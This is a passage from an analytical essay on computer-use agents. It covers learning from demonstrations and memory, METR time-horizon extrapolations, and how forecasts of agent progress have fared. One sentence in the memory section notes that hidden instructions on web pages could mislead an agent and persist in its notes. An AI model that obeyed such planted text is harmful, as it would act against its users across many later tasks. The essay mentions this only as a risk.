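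It's unclear how much either method helped NorthCUA. The report's main text doesn't compare them with the same number of ordinary attempts or say how many of the 3,000 long demonstrations they produced. The second dashboard attempt might have succeeded without the revised skill, though the skill addressed the exact errors in the first attempt.

When an agent had a skill or milestone to guide it, that guidance stays in the training example. The model therefore learns what to do when it has the guidance, which it may not have in use. A fair test would be to remove the guidance and see whether the retrained model can complete the task alone.

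### Can an agent outdo the models that taught it?

An agent can do better than its teacher's average by imitating only the teacher's successes. Suppose a teacher completes a task 30% of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent learns to repeat a successful attempt reliably, it will complete the task much more often than its teacher, even though it only copies what the teacher did.

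To go further, an agent has to find solutions that the teacher wouldn't have found in a reasonable number of attempts. Skills and milestones can help because they let later attempts build on earlier discoveries. RL can also help if the rewards are reliable and the agent can explore safely, as Hu and colleagues note. AlphaZero used RL to discover strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But those games have exact rules, and the program could play against itself very quickly.

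The evidence from computer use is mixed. EvoCUA-32B, MintAct's teacher model on the desktop, scored 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified, according to its developers. MintAct-8B finished at 48.9%, but it has a quarter as many parameters and had a lower step limit, so it might have outscored a teacher of its own size.

NorthCUA-Pro scored highest on the same benchmark among the models its developers compared. It may therefore be better at short tasks than the models that produced its demonstrations, but the main text doesn't name them. On the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, it scored 11 points below Claude Fable 5.1. NorthCUA shows that developers can build a very strong agent from machine-generated attempts, but not yet that the cycle can keep producing better agents without stronger outside models.

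### Keeping notes instead of retraining

The second route keeps the model's weights fixed and changes its input. The agent chooses its action from π(· | hₜ, *m*), where hₜ is the history of the current attempt and *m* is the notes that the harness retrieves. Better notes can lead to better actions. Silver and Sutton count this as learning too, because their definition of RL includes agents that adapt to feedback in their context.

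The simplest notes last for a single task. NorthCUA's harness lets an agent write down an invoice total before it switches from the spreadsheet to the report. The agent can also record constraints, decisions, failed approaches and unfinished work. If the total later changes, a new note replaces the old one. When the harness summarizes older history, it leaves out screen coordinates, which may no longer be correct. It also distinguishes between an export the agent requested and a file it saw. Because these notes belong to one task and session, they help the agent finish its current work but don't make it better at later tasks.

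To learn across tasks, an agent needs to store something it can use in later tasks. A full trajectory preserves every detail but is long and mostly irrelevant to a new task. A workflow is a shorter list of the steps that worked, such as the menus to open when exporting a report. A skill usually adds when to use the procedure and how to check the result. Lessons are the most general notes, such as checking whether a search has more than one page of results before answering.

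To find the right note, the harness usually compares the new request with the descriptions of stored notes and adds the closest matches to the prompt. These matches can be wrong. A request to "close the account" might bring up instructions for deleting a customer when the user wanted to close the month's books. Notes also go out of date when the software changes, so a person or program has to revise or delete them. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant to mislead an agent. If the agent copied those into its permanent notes, one page could affect many later tasks.

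### Tests with and without memory

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest tests of whether agents can learn from their own experience. After each web task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the benchmark's own checks, and wrote down general lessons from the attempt. The agent then retrieved the most relevant lessons for later tasks. On WebArena, this raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, from 40.5% to 48.8%.

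These are large gains for a method that needs no training, especially since nobody told the agent which attempts had really succeeded. But WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so an agent often gets a task similar to an earlier one. The gains would probably be smaller in more varied work and might be larger in repetitive work.

More memory didn't always help. On the benchmark's 187 shopping tasks, the agent completed 39.0% with no memory and 49.7% with lessons from one past attempt. With lessons from two, three and four attempts, it completed 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. The drop from one attempt to four is only ten tasks and could partly be chance, but less relevant notes may plausibly have distracted the agent.

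The form of the notes also mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues let their system draw lessons from failed attempts too, its success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 46.5% to 49.7%. When they added failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that stores procedures, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A likely explanation is that a failed attempt can show an agent what to avoid but doesn't give it a good procedure to follow.

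An agent can lose what it has learned when it rewrites its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes as it worked through tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that agents operate with code. At one point its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by adding and editing small entries separately.

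OS-Marathon's recorded demonstrations and MacAgentBench's recipes suggest that good instructions help on desktops, but the agents didn't write those instructions. To test whether desktop agents can teach themselves this way, researchers would have to compare the same agent with no skills, with skills it wrote, and with skills an expert wrote.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that these methods don't come close to the way people learn at work. His essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, draws on more than a hundred hours of trying to build language-model tools for his podcast. The models were mediocre at jobs such as finding good clips. That might have been acceptable in a new employee, but he couldn't help the models improve. A human editor would notice what worked, think about their mistakes, and pick up many small habits over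 six months. Patel thinks this ability, called *continual learning*, is a large part of what makes people valuable, so agents without it can't replace them in most jobs.

He compares the usual remedy to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student plays once and makes a mistake. You send the student away and write instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone but has to play well after reading them. No student will learn to play this way, however carefully you revise the instructions.

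Models do adapt within a conversation, and Patel agrees that they can become quite useful after enough feedback in one session. One argument is therefore that a longer context window will solve the problem, but it is difficult to keep a session going long enough. If each of the 318 calls that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged on OSWorld 2.0 returned a screenshot of 1,500 tokens, about two such tasks would fill a window of a million tokens, while a person could do about 25 of them in a 40-hour week. To keep working, the agent would have to discard or condense most of what it saw, and Patel worries that a summary loses the detail that makes experience valuable.

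Another reply is that good written notes can preserve enough of what an agent learns. The saxophone comparison seems too pessimistic about this for computer use. An agent can easily write down a surprising chart setting, or that one manager has to approve all purchases over $500. New employees learn many things like this, and some companies already put them in manuals. Notes are less helpful for judging which moment in an interview will interest an audience, or when a colleague's message means that something has gone wrong. So written memory could take an agent quite far in routine administration, but less far in jobs that depend on taste or judgment.

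Developers could also retrain models often, using records from real work. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, argued on Patel's podcast that current methods could automate most white-collar tasks if companies collected enough data on each. A model that had learned bookkeeping from thousands of firms wouldn't need to learn it again at each new one. Patel answers that jobs contain many small tasks specific to one workplace, and nobody will build a training environment for each. At the prices that Barber and Denain heard, 500 practice tasks for one office would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. That would be cheap for training that thousands of firms need, but not for training in the habits of a single office.

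Another difficulty with retraining on live work is that GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, but an agent can send a real expense claim only once. A developer could copy the files into a virtual machine and let the agent practise there, but it is harder to simulate the response of a finance manager who might reject the claim. Narrow practice can also weaken other abilities. For example, practice on imitation desktops lowered MintAct's score on more realistic ones.

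In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel added that laboratories wouldn't spend so much on teaching models to use browsers and Excel if they expected those models to learn on the job soon. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if every copy of an agent could learn Excel from scratch, teaching the skill once before release would be cheaper. Employers similarly like to hire people who already know Excel. The spending does suggest that laboratories can't yet rely on learning after release.

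If agents did acquire this ability, they would have a big advantage over human employees, whose experience stays mostly in their own heads. A lesson learned by one copy of a model could reach all the others. Patel himself expects that such agents would improve very quickly. Sharing lessons this way would require a method of combining them without spreading one customer's secrets or mistakes to everyone else.

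There is still little evidence from actual workplaces. Leon Furze's account of his work with Claude can't show whether the agent improved with practice, because he didn't count its successes. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the agent's experience, since companies often replace the model behind an agent and users learn to write better instructions. To measure learning on the job, an employer would have to keep the model fixed and give similar work to one agent that kept its notes and another that started fresh each day.

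## What would follow if the measured trends continued?

If computer-use agents keep improving as fast as they seem to have since early 2025, then sometime between spring 2027 and early 2028 they will be able to complete about half of the computer tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. This estimate rests on a few benchmark scores and an assumed formula, and it could easily be wrong by a year or more. It uses the *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), mostly for programming and research tasks.

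### From a score to a time horizon

METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that links the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is a slope that controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. With β at 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

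In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this curve to nine existing benchmarks. Most of them published only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both h and β, so for those METR assumed a slope β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks. It then searched for the horizon h that, given the benchmark's task lengths, would produce the model's actual score.

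METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, for which it also had detailed results. The shortcut's horizons were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where difficulty rises much more steeply with task length, and it overestimated the horizons of the best models there.

For OSWorld, METR also adjusted the human times, because people completed only 72.36% of the tasks. It divided each time by 0.7236, which gives the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. This raises the median from 112 seconds to about 155.

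### What METR found for computer use

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, at about two minutes in March 2025, but were growing at a similar rate.

METR therefore described computer use as about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take almost two years at four months each. If both kinds of horizon keep growing at the same rate, computer use will stay about two years behind and the gap will stay 50-fold.

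METR also suggested that domains where models could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. This follows from the trend if the trend lasts. A two-minute horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 13 hours in five years, and one that doubles every four months would reach more than 1,000 hours.

The evidence for computer use was thin, as METR acknowledged. OSWorld was the only computer-use benchmark in the study that gave agents images, since WebArena gave them the text of web pages. METR had no OSWorld results for individual tasks, so it couldn't check the assumed slope, or even whether agents found the longer tasks harder. In video understanding, longer videos were hardly any harder, and METR concluded that a horizon might not be meaningful there. The leaderboards also mixed results from different harnesses.

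Time horizons also grow more slowly in some domains than in others. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR had too few examples of domains that start far behind to say whether they catch up or stagnate.

### A rough estimate for 2026

The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 and lists no new estimate for computer use. The estimate below is a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on OSWorld 2.0, not a published result.

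Suppose that every OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 96 minutes, the benchmark's median. Rearranging METR's formula for a success rate s gives

h = 96 × 2^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / 0.6).

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in June 2026. Its odds of success were 0.206 / 0.794, or 0.259, and the natural logarithm of 0.259 is −1.35. Dividing by 0.6 gives −2.25, so its horizon is 2.25 doublings below 96 minutes, or about 20 minutes. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists two results for Claude Opus 5, 44.3% and 31.4%. The same calculation gives horizons of about 74 minutes and 39 minutes.

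The horizon grew from about 2 minutes in March 2025 to 20 minutes in June 2026. That is 3.3 doublings in 15 months, or one about every 4.5 months. The higher result for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, implies 5.2 doublings in 16 months, or one about every three months. The next table continues both trends.

| Starting point | Horizon in 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 8 hours | Reaches 40 hours |
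|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | 20 minutes | 4.5 months | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 39 minutes | 3.7 months | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 74 minutes | 3 months | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with METR's older seven-month trend | 20 minutes | 7 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 |

An agent with an eight-hour horizon would still fail half of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, it would complete 80% of tasks about a fifth that long, or 97 minutes. That is almost exactly the median task length in OSWorld 2.0, so the first three rows also imply that agents would complete about 80% of that benchmark between spring 2027 and early 2028. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be limited to about two and a half minutes. This figure is speculative, because METR says it would need many more tasks to measure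 a horizon at that reliability.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The slope matters most when a score is far from 50%. With a true slope of 0.4, Opus 4.8's horizon would be 9 minutes instead of 20, and with a slope of 0.9 it would be 34 minutes. Across the same range of slopes, the higher Opus 5 result would vary only between about 65 and 81 minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* now provides a little evidence about the slope. It groups its tasks into five bands by how long they take humans and gives each model's completion rate in each band, which is closer to the detail that METR lacked. GPT-5.5's overall score of 13.0% implies a horizon of about 11 minutes. The table compares GPT-5.5's actual results with what the formula predicts for that horizon, assuming typical task lengths of 30, 65, 110, 150 and 230 minutes for the five bands.

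| Human time | Predicted success | GPT-5.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 30% | 24% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 18% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 12% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 9% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 7% | 0% |

Each group contains only 17 to 25 tasks, so these differences could be due to chance, and 0.6 looks like a reasonable guess. But an 11-minute horizon is an extrapolation, because it is shorter than most tasks in the benchmark. Using the same five lengths instead of a single 96-minute task lowers the horizon for Opus 4.8 from 20 to 16 minutes and the higher horizon for Opus 5 from 74 to 67 minutes.

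As another check, Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 17 minutes if every task takes the adjusted median of 155 seconds. This is close to the 20 minutes from the long tasks, but the agreement is partly luck. About a tenth of the short tasks contain serious errors. If Opus 4.8 failed all of those, it completed about 93% of the sound ones, and its horizon would be 49 minutes. Short tasks also no longer separate the best models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports a score of 83.4% on OSWorld for Claude Opus 5, practically the same as Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 does much better on long tasks.

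The human times for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 aren't comparable. The March 2025 figure uses the times of people new to the software, adjusted for their failures. The OSWorld 2.0 times are estimates for a skilled user, and they aren't adjusted for failures because the benchmark has no human success rate. If a skilled user would need half as long as a newcomer for the original tasks, the horizon in March 2025 was one minute, and Opus 4.8's result implies that the horizon has doubled every 3.5 months. Opus 4.8 also used far more steps and money per task than agents on OSWorld did in early 2025, so part of the growth in the horizon may reflect bigger budgets.

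Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Obstacles such as moving pop-ups can make tasks that people finish quickly hard for agents, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to computer use. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows on several operating systems, points to the opposite case, in which people can be slow at repetitive data entry that an agent may do efficiently.

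A single horizon also hides large differences within computer use. In *OSExpert* (2026), agents succeeded on at most 10% of tasks that involved unseen interfaces or very precise actions, and they took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts. An agent that could handle an hour of familiar office work might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes or less in a program it had never seen.

### Comparison with software

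In January 2026, METR put the software horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March it corrected a mistake in its method, which affected some of these values. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. That is 36 times Opus 4.8's estimated 20 minutes for computer use, just below METR's earlier range of 40 to 100 times. The two Opus 5 results would reduce the gap to between 10 and 18 times, but newer models have presumably improved at software as well.

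Computer use also seems to lag software by about as long as before, or slightly less. OpenAI's o1 had a software horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, up from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, so software probably passed 20 minutes in the second half of 2024. Opus 4.8 reached a similar level in computer use one and a half to two years later. Software passed 74 minutes in early 2025, about a year and a half before Opus 5 reached a similar level in computer use.

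Software horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Growth appears to have accelerated, but the latest figure depends a lot on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

The newest values are also very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the recent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The software trend is therefore a weak guide at the long horizons that matter most for extrapolating computer use.

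In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing about automation from the measure, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human participants are a small, biased sample. The problem with the participants would affect the horizons more than their growth. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models could be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. METR itself says that models do worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

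Applying a horizon from one field to another can mislead. Epoch AI points out that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do hardly any office work.

### Why growth might speed up

Computer use might catch up with software work quickly if agents were held back mainly by their trouble with the screen. METR cites a finding from the original OSWorld experiments that more than 75% of 550 failed attempts involved inaccurate clicks, even though the agents' plans were often detailed and correct. If a model can plan an hour's work but misses the button, better clicking could let it use an ability it already has. If software horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double six times in two years. To close a 36-fold gap in that time, computer-use horizons would need about five more doublings than that, or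 one about every two months.

Difficulty with clicking can't fully explain the short horizons, because they were also short on WebArena, where agents read text. Better visual perception also wouldn't fix the main weakness of the June 2026 agents, which was losing track of the task. Some perception problems do remain. In Dong's test, which divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, and incorrect clicks were still one of the main types of failure among the models tested.

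Agents have partly solved the problem by avoiding the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces in 71% of its runs and had trouble reading the screen in 20%. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 14% and 46%. Where an office task can be done without the screen, an agent can draw on its much longer time horizon on software tasks. I would expect the fastest growth on such tasks, and much less in programs that can only be used through their windows and buttons.

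### Why growth might slow down

The rise from 2 to 20 minutes may have been easier than further growth will be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, a trend that starts in March 2025 mostly covers the range where difficulty hardly increases, and growth should slow soon after agents pass 30 minutes. Both Opus 5 results are already above 30 minutes, which is some evidence against an abrupt slowdown, but they differ by a factor of almost two.

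Developers may also train agents specifically to do well on benchmarks. METR notes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with RL. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original test of software tasks had very few tasks in some ranges of length. Many of those were cybersecurity contests, so a laboratory could raise its models' measured horizon by training on such contests. Developers could target OSWorld 2.0 in a similar way, because its 108 tasks are public. If Opus 4.8 had learned to complete 11 more of them, its estimated horizon would have risen from 20 to about 38 minutes. Such training makes the measured trend steeper for a while without making agents much better at other work, and the gains end once agents can complete all the benchmark's tasks.

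Feedback also gets slower as tasks get longer. Steel.dev reports that in OpenAI's simulation of response times, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task. In that time, a virtual desktop could run 15 five-minute attempts, each with its own reward. Faster models such as GPT-6 Astra can offset part of this delay, but an agent practising on day-long tasks will still produce few results per machine. It is also harder to judge whether a long task was done well.

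METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models on tasks related to AI research, including some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. RL is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This difficulty may affect routine office work less than research, because an expense claim is much easier to check than a new evaluation. A day-long assignment is more likely than a shorter one to include both kinds of work.

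The last constraint is computing power. If each attempt takes longer in proportion to the horizon and developers keep making the same number of attempts, they need about 6 times as much machine time each year when the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and 16 times as much when it doubles every three months. No laboratory could keep up the faster rate for long just by buying hardware. A laboratory would also need faster agents, skills that carry over from short tasks to long ones, or more learning from each attempt, even though RL seems to bring diminishing returns.

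## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they done?

Forecasters were fairly accurate about how well computer-use agents would do on short tasks in 2025. The largest group of forecasters guessed too low for the end of the year, and the best-known forecast for that summer was too high. Predictions about how much people would use the agents, or how much AI companies would earn, were further off, some too high and others too low.

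### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024, when the best agent completed 24.5% of OSWorld tasks, the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey asked people to predict the best score by December 31, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30 and January 20. In a review of the results, Epoch AI counts 352 answers to the OSWorld question, with a median forecast of 60%, which would have closed about three quarters of the gap between the best agent and the human baseline of 72.4%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, just above that baseline.

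Most respondents found the survey through posts on X or the newsletter of AI Digest, the site that ran it. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Respondents underestimated this score even though they expected very fast progress, so a more typical group would probably have guessed lower.

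Respondents who gave high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as a collection of engineering problems that could be solved with enough time and effort. Those who gave low forecasts thought it required combining vision with language, which models were bad at. Epoch AI thinks the second argument is overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The low forecasters may therefore have overestimated how much the test depends on vision, even if they were right that models were weak at it.

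Some respondents also gave an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For OSWorld, 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges did contain it. This is weak evidence of good calibration because all 127 ranges concern the same event, and a surprising result would have made most of these people look overconfident. Epoch AI may also have calculated the 85.8% figure before it raised the outcome to 72.6%.

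### Metaculus and Manifold

A few people on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, did better than the survey. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold's users bet play money. The Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) drew only about a dozen forecasters. Manifold had a market with the same title, and an early version of it closed in February 2025.

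| Forecast | Date | People | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 352 | 60% |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | 10 | 70.8% |
| Manifold, early version | February 2025 | 9 | About 73% |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | 11 | 72.3% |
| Metaculus | Latest estimate | 12 | 71.9% |

The Manifold median comes from adding up the probabilities that traders gave to each range of scores. They considered 80% to 90% the most likely range, with a 24% chance, and gave the correct range of 70% to 80% a 21% chance.

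The Metaculus forecasters came within about two points of the outcome, but this is weak evidence of skill. There were only about a dozen of them, so they could have been right by luck. The survey's organizers had given 24.5% as the best score so far, but by February the forecasters had probably also seen the 38.1% that OpenAI announced for Operator in January.

It was also unclear which scores would count. The survey question referred to the original OSWorld, which XLANG replaced with the corrected version in July 2025. In the discussion on Manifold, Eli Lifland, who was responsible for the survey's results, at first planned to estimate what the best agent would have scored on the original tasks. The organizers eventually accepted 72.6%, which Agent S3 scored on the corrected version. Even after the year ended, traders gave the correct range only an 83% chance.

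Agent S3 had also made ten attempts at each task. The rules that Manifold copied from the survey exclude systems that submit several attempts and use the benchmark's grader to find a correct one. One trader argued that Agent S3 qualified because it uses its own judge instead. But the rules also exclude any system that spends more on computing than a person would earn for doing the same task. Ten attempts at a task with GPT-5 cost at least $7.20, which would pay someone earning $25 an hour for about 17 minutes. The median OSWorld task took the students under two minutes. With one attempt per task, the agent averaged 66.0%. By that stricter measure, the survey's median was 6 points too low instead of almost 13.

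### AI 2027 and the summer of 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario published on April 3, 2025 by Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines AI systems taking over their own development by 2027. In a footnote, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%. It estimated that a typical skilled non-expert would score 70%.

In mid-July the best score was 45.2%. A forum post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), concluded that progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. Its author guessed that agents might take twice as long as predicted to reach 65%. Doubling the whole scenario's timeline would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, but agreed that the result was a reason to expect slightly longer timelines.

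By early October the same forecast looked much more accurate. Anthropic had reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, and Agent S3 reached about 70% on October 3 by choosing among ten attempts. Another forum post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), argued that the predictions for August had come true a few weeks late.

Several commenters disagreed, mainly because the new scores came from the corrected benchmark. The correction lowered the score of Operator's model but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28% to about 36%. One commenter estimated that the best score on the original tasks was still about 56%. Another pointed out that being a month or two late is a large error in a forecast made about four months ahead.

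The end of August seems a fair deadline, since the scenario's timeline places this chapter there. CoAct-1, the best agent that month, scored 60.8% on the corrected tasks, about four points short of 65%. Agents passed 65% in early October with ten attempts allowed, and around December with only one. Agents took roughly six to eight months to reach the score instead of the predicted five, so progress on OSWorld ran at about 60% to 80% of the predicted pace.

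AI Futures Project's own overall grade for the scenario is similar. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual speed of progress with the scenario's on 15 quantitative predictions and concludes that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the group considers less informative than measures of what AI can do, so it averaged by category instead.

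They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. One was that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". Their forecast, one of the most aggressive public forecasts of AI progress, predicted high scores and low adoption in the same year, and was roughly right about both.

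Stretching a whole scenario to fit one early miss is risky. In July this method gave a delay of about two years, but in the October discussion, someone who applied it to the newer scores got five months. AI Futures Project also rescales its scenario, but it uses all 15 predictions. That is a better basis than one benchmark, though it still assumes that early and late progress will fall behind by similar amounts. At 65% of the original pace, the final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

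### The year agents didn't join the workforce

Some company leaders expected agents to change how people worked in 2025. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during the year and noticeably change what companies produced. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

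Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, says in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this happened. He accepts that coding agents had become impressive, but argues that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work and that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees the industry had promised. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spends 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

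Newport's account of 2025 seems broadly right, and the authors of *AI 2027* agree with him that computer-use agents had few users. His evidence about what agents could do is weaker. One failed menu doesn't show how often agents fail, and by October the best systems were completing 60% to 70% of short desktop tasks. (Altman had also said only that agents *may* join the workforce, so his prediction was less bold than it sounded.)

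Newport cites two other skeptics as if they agreed, but their claims differ. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told him that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what companies had promised, which implies that good agents will require a different technology. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent rather than the year. That implies good agents will arrive, but more slowly than the industry predicted.

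As of 2026, the best agents complete most of OSWorld's short tasks, so the claim that agents built on language models can't handle ordinary menus and forms is no longer plausible. The best completion rate on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0 also rose by at least half within months, which counts against any claim that the technology had reached its limit in 2025. But Marcus could reply that an agent that leaves more than half of its long assignments unfinished isn't a digital employee. Karpathy's decade has barely begun, and rapid progress on benchmarks in its first year is compatible with slow progress toward an agent that people can trust with a job.

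### Forecasts that are still open

Few open forecasts are about computer use itself, but several are about work that would depend on it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a new edition of the survey. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* copies one of the new questions. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's finished project good enough when they compare it with a person's.

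State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a longer-range forecast about learning on the job. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives predictions about software tasks by AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Dwarkesh Patel made a prediction about office administration in his June 2025 essay on continual learning.

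| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI can "organize a child's birthday party for 20ish guests" | End of 2026 | About 80% likely |
| Cotra | AI can "organize a typical-complexity wedding with 100 guests" | End of 2026 | About 20% likely |
| Manifold | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | End of 2026 | Median of about 30%, as of February 2026 |
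| State of AI Report | An agent "halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work" | 2027 | Predicted, with no probability |
| Patel | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Even odds |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI completes 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | None | Median of 2030 (experts) and 2028 (superforecasters) |

Cotra's party is close to a pure test of computer use. The AI would have to find a date, write the invitations, track replies, and order suitable food and decorations within a budget. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim results in August. She had consulted two AI models and got different answers. One was that an agent had probably organized such a party without anyone reporting it, and the other was that this probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned toward the second answer but called the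 result unclear. She suspected that an agent might manage a party, but only with more preparation and expense than a child's birthday justifies.

Cotra thought AI agents were "very clearly far" from organizing a wedding. An agent would have to negotiate with a venue, caterers and photographers over a long period, and she expected poor reliability and judgment to matter much more in a project of that size. Companies would have a strong incentive to sell such a service, so she thought she would have heard of one if it existed.

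Her other predictions suggest that this kind of work is improving more slowly than mathematics or software. By March her estimate for software time horizons looked too low, and by August she considered progress in mathematics well ahead of her forecasts. Progress in logistics was only roughly on track. She notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tends to favor AI.

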